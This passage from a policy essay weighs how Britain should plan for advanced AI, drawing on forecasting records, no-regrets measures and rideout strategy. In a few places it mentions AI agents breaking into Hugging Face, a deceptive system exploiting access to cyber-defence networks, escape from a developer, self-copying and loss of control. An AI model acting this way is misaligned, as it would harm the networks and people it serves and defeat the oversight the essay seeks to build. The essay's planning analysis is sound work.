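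The choice is also rarely all or nothing, because the first few million pounds usually achieve more than the last. If £50 million spent on testing models and investigating incidents removed a thousandth of a 10 per cent risk, it would be worth £300 million, or £6 for every pound spent, which is twice the return on cyber defence in the example. A sensible budget might then put most of the money into cyber defence and a modest amount into the extreme case.

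Some researchers distrust assigning such probabilities at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, list one from 2024 whose title calls probabilities of existential risk from AI "too unreliable to inform policy". They object that a number makes speculation look like measurement. This is a good reason not to enter a single figure in the risk register. It matters less for a threshold, like the 2 per cent in the encryption example, unless the threshold falls in the middle of the range that experts dispute. Expected loss is also the same for steady small losses and a single ruinous one when their averages match, although a country can recover from the small losses.

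### Whether "low probability" still fits

"Low probability" can refer to the chance that AI advances rapidly, that rapid progress transforms society within a few years, or that the result is a disaster, and the evidence differs for each.

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

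Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more favourable assessment of a different group, whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The table combines results from both sources. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OSWorld tests simple tasks on a computer.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
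| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI's survey: FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI's survey: OSWorld score by the end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
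| Most forecasters: effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | no large effect | no large effect |

The largest forecasting error in Epoch AI's survey was on a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because cyber attack is the danger from AI that most concerns British planners today. One reason for caution about the whole record is that most of these questions concern benchmarks. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, so forecasts of messier abilities might have been more accurate.

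Official language has also shifted. NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said in September 2026 that there is a "realistic possibility" of superintelligent systems within five years. Planners can therefore no longer call rapid AI progress unlikely.

It is much more doubtful that society will change as fast as the technology. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which were transformative but still "normal". In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that many bottlenecks lie between a more capable model and its effects on the world, and that he expected those effects to take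 decades.

The economy so far supports those who expect AI's effects to arrive slowly. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that those who predicted rapid progress in AI were right, and finds the absence of growth and job losses more puzzling as a result. British planners could therefore be somewhat less worried about mass unemployment or a collapse in tax revenue, since both would probably build up over several years.

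Slow adoption by businesses is not reassuring about security. A bank has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and replace old software before it benefits from a new model, but a criminal can start using the model the same day. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anybody to adopt them. AI companies also adopt their own models quickly, so their research could speed up while work elsewhere changes little.

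In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Four months later, AISI told Burnham that this had come a lot closer. Narayanan still doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and an August 2026 essay in the guide argues that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

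Opinions vary most on the chance of disaster, which is also the question with the least evidence. NDTV reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Other specialists would say it is close to zero, and no record of past forecasts can show who is right.

Suppose a planner puts the chance of fast progress at 50 per cent, the chance that it then transforms society within a few years at 40 per cent, and the chance that such a transformation ends in disaster at 10 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 2 per cent chance of disaster. If the planner raises the chance of fast progress to 80 per cent because of Todd's scores, the result rises only to 3.2 per cent, whereas raising the chance that a transformation ends in disaster from 10 to 30 per cent would triple the result. A loss of control could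 also happen before society had changed much, so the true total would be somewhat higher. "Low probability" may therefore still describe an AI catastrophe accurately, but a 2 or 3 per cent chance over five years would be far from negligible.

### Measures that help in most futures

Planners can avoid part of this argument by choosing measures that are worthwhile whoever is right. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together members of Congress and security experts to look for such "no regrets" actions. Participants broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous systems could pose serious risks, even though the timing is uncertain and people dispute what AGI means. In *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, RAND (2026) proposed making resilience the central aim of policy, meaning the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Jackson (2026), in *Winning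 the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treated resilience and risk management as part of competing well in AI, which might appeal to ministers who see AI mainly as an opportunity.

Cyber defence is the best example of a measure that is useful whether AI advances quickly or stalls. Organisations will still face today's criminals if AI stalls, and rapid progress would bring more attackers with better tools. Strong defences would also leave fewer computers for an AI system to break into if it escaped from its developer.

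Incident reporting is cheaper and almost as widely useful. Reports of near misses help engineers fix ordinary faults and give AISI evidence about extraordinary ones. They might also help diplomats. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* used a mathematical model to work out when two rival states could trust each other to hold back in a race to AGI. A government that cannot see what its own AI companies are doing cannot prove to other governments that it is keeping a promise. On this account, incident reports, licences and registers of large computers are "security architecture", and Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would need something like them. In the model, checking becomes less effective once the rivals believe AGI is close, because little time remains to punish cheating. These measures therefore do more good the earlier a government adopts them.

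A Canadian exercise helps show where such measures stop being enough. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a March 2025 workshop at which about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered five versions of 2030. Stronger cyber defence is among the main responses to the mildest version, in which AI stalls. Where AI becomes highly capable but stays short of AGI, the main responses are to manage economic disruption and coordinate regulation. For the three versions with superintelligence, every main response is international cooperation, whether to avoid war between rival powers, to stop one power from dominating everyone else, or to prevent anyone from building a system that nobody can control.

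Some measures help in some scenarios but do harm in others. Rapid adoption of AI makes Britain richer if progress is slow or well controlled, but it increases the damage if America withdraws its models or the systems are misaligned. The workshop report recommends promoting reliable AI and identifying areas, such as nuclear launch and critical infrastructure, where governments may need to limit it. In Take-Off, AI-powered cyber defence could also give a deceptive system access to the networks it is meant to protect.

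The shared measures also do little about unemployment or lost tax revenue, and an incident report helps only if somebody recognises what it means, which nobody does in Take-Off. Funding the shared measures first is sensible, but the remaining decisions are mostly about diplomacy, the limits of automation and who may order a system to stop. These decisions cost little money but need a lot of ministers' time.

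### A dedicated plan or many existing ones

Britain now spreads those decisions across many plans. The main alternative is Negele and colleagues' December 2025 proposal that the President of the European Commission order an AGI Preparedness Report. An independent author of the highest political standing would lead a small team and deliver the report within about six months. It would cover how Europe could benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions could cope with rapid change, and how it could support international stability.

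They chose a report over a list of immediate actions because a mistake could waste hundreds of billions of euros on data centres if the technology changed direction, and Europe might get only a few attempts before AGI arrived. AGI would also affect economic, social, foreign and security policy together, so departments would need to work from the same assumptions. Their report judged it safer to plan for an early arrival, because most of that preparation would still be useful if AGI came late.

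Their model was Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which also shows the idea's weakness. A year later, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of the report's 383 recommendations. The report influenced European political debate much more than policy. Six months is also a long time given how fast AI is advancing.

There is a good case for leaving AI in the existing plans. The people who run hospitals, power stations and submarines know what could go wrong with them, and a separate AGI plan could easily become a document that only AI specialists read. Existing plans also come with budgets and staff. But the British experience shows that some risks tend to end up in none of these plans. Loss of control, for instance, was in the risk register of a department that Burnham then abolished.

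Britain needs a long report less than the EU does. Negele and colleagues were responding to Europe's poor understanding of frontier AI, and they noted that its AI bodies have fewer resources and a less focused mandate than AISI. British ministers already have GO-Science's scenarios and AISI's tests, and they do not need 27 governments to agree. But they have not decided who does what. A short document from Burnham's Cabinet committee could name a lead minister for each kind of AI emergency, set common assumptions and leave the details to departments.

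### Riding out the transition

A plan also needs an aim. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States aim to get through the transition to AGI without a strategic disaster, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that neither side saw much to gain from attacking.

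The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s each superpower feared that a surprise attack could disarm it, so its leaders felt pressure to act quickly in a crisis. By the late 1960s both had forces that could survive an attack, so their leaders could wait. RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast from September, compares progress toward AGI to shooting unmapped rapids, where a government has only limited control over its speed and surviving is a large part of the task.

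The nuclear analogy suits Britain even better than America, because Britain has less control over the pace of AI development. Britain could adopt much of the strategy without first deciding when AGI is likely to arrive. It could protect data centres, keep essential services running without foreign models, and keep its submarines hidden. But the analogy holds only if the prospect of failure or retaliation can deter the enemy, and a misaligned AI system might not respond to either. In that case, resilience would provide more time to respond, which would help only if someone had already worked out how to use it.

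*Maintaining Freedom of Action* (Chessen, 2026), another RAND strategy, puts more weight on when to commit. It describes seven typical strategies for superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each depends on assumptions nobody can yet confirm. Chessen argues that committing too early or too late would close off options, so the United States should build up its advantages and keep its choices open.

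Keeping options open can become an excuse for delay, and some options expire. New encryption cannot protect secrets that an adversary has already recorded, and a right to test foreign models would be of little use once their developers had moved the dangerous work entirely in-house. The committee could guard against delay by deciding in advance what would trigger each step. For example, if AISI reported that a model could copy itself to outside computers without help, ministers would already have agreed who calls the developer, which government networks disconnect from the model, and when to tell the public.
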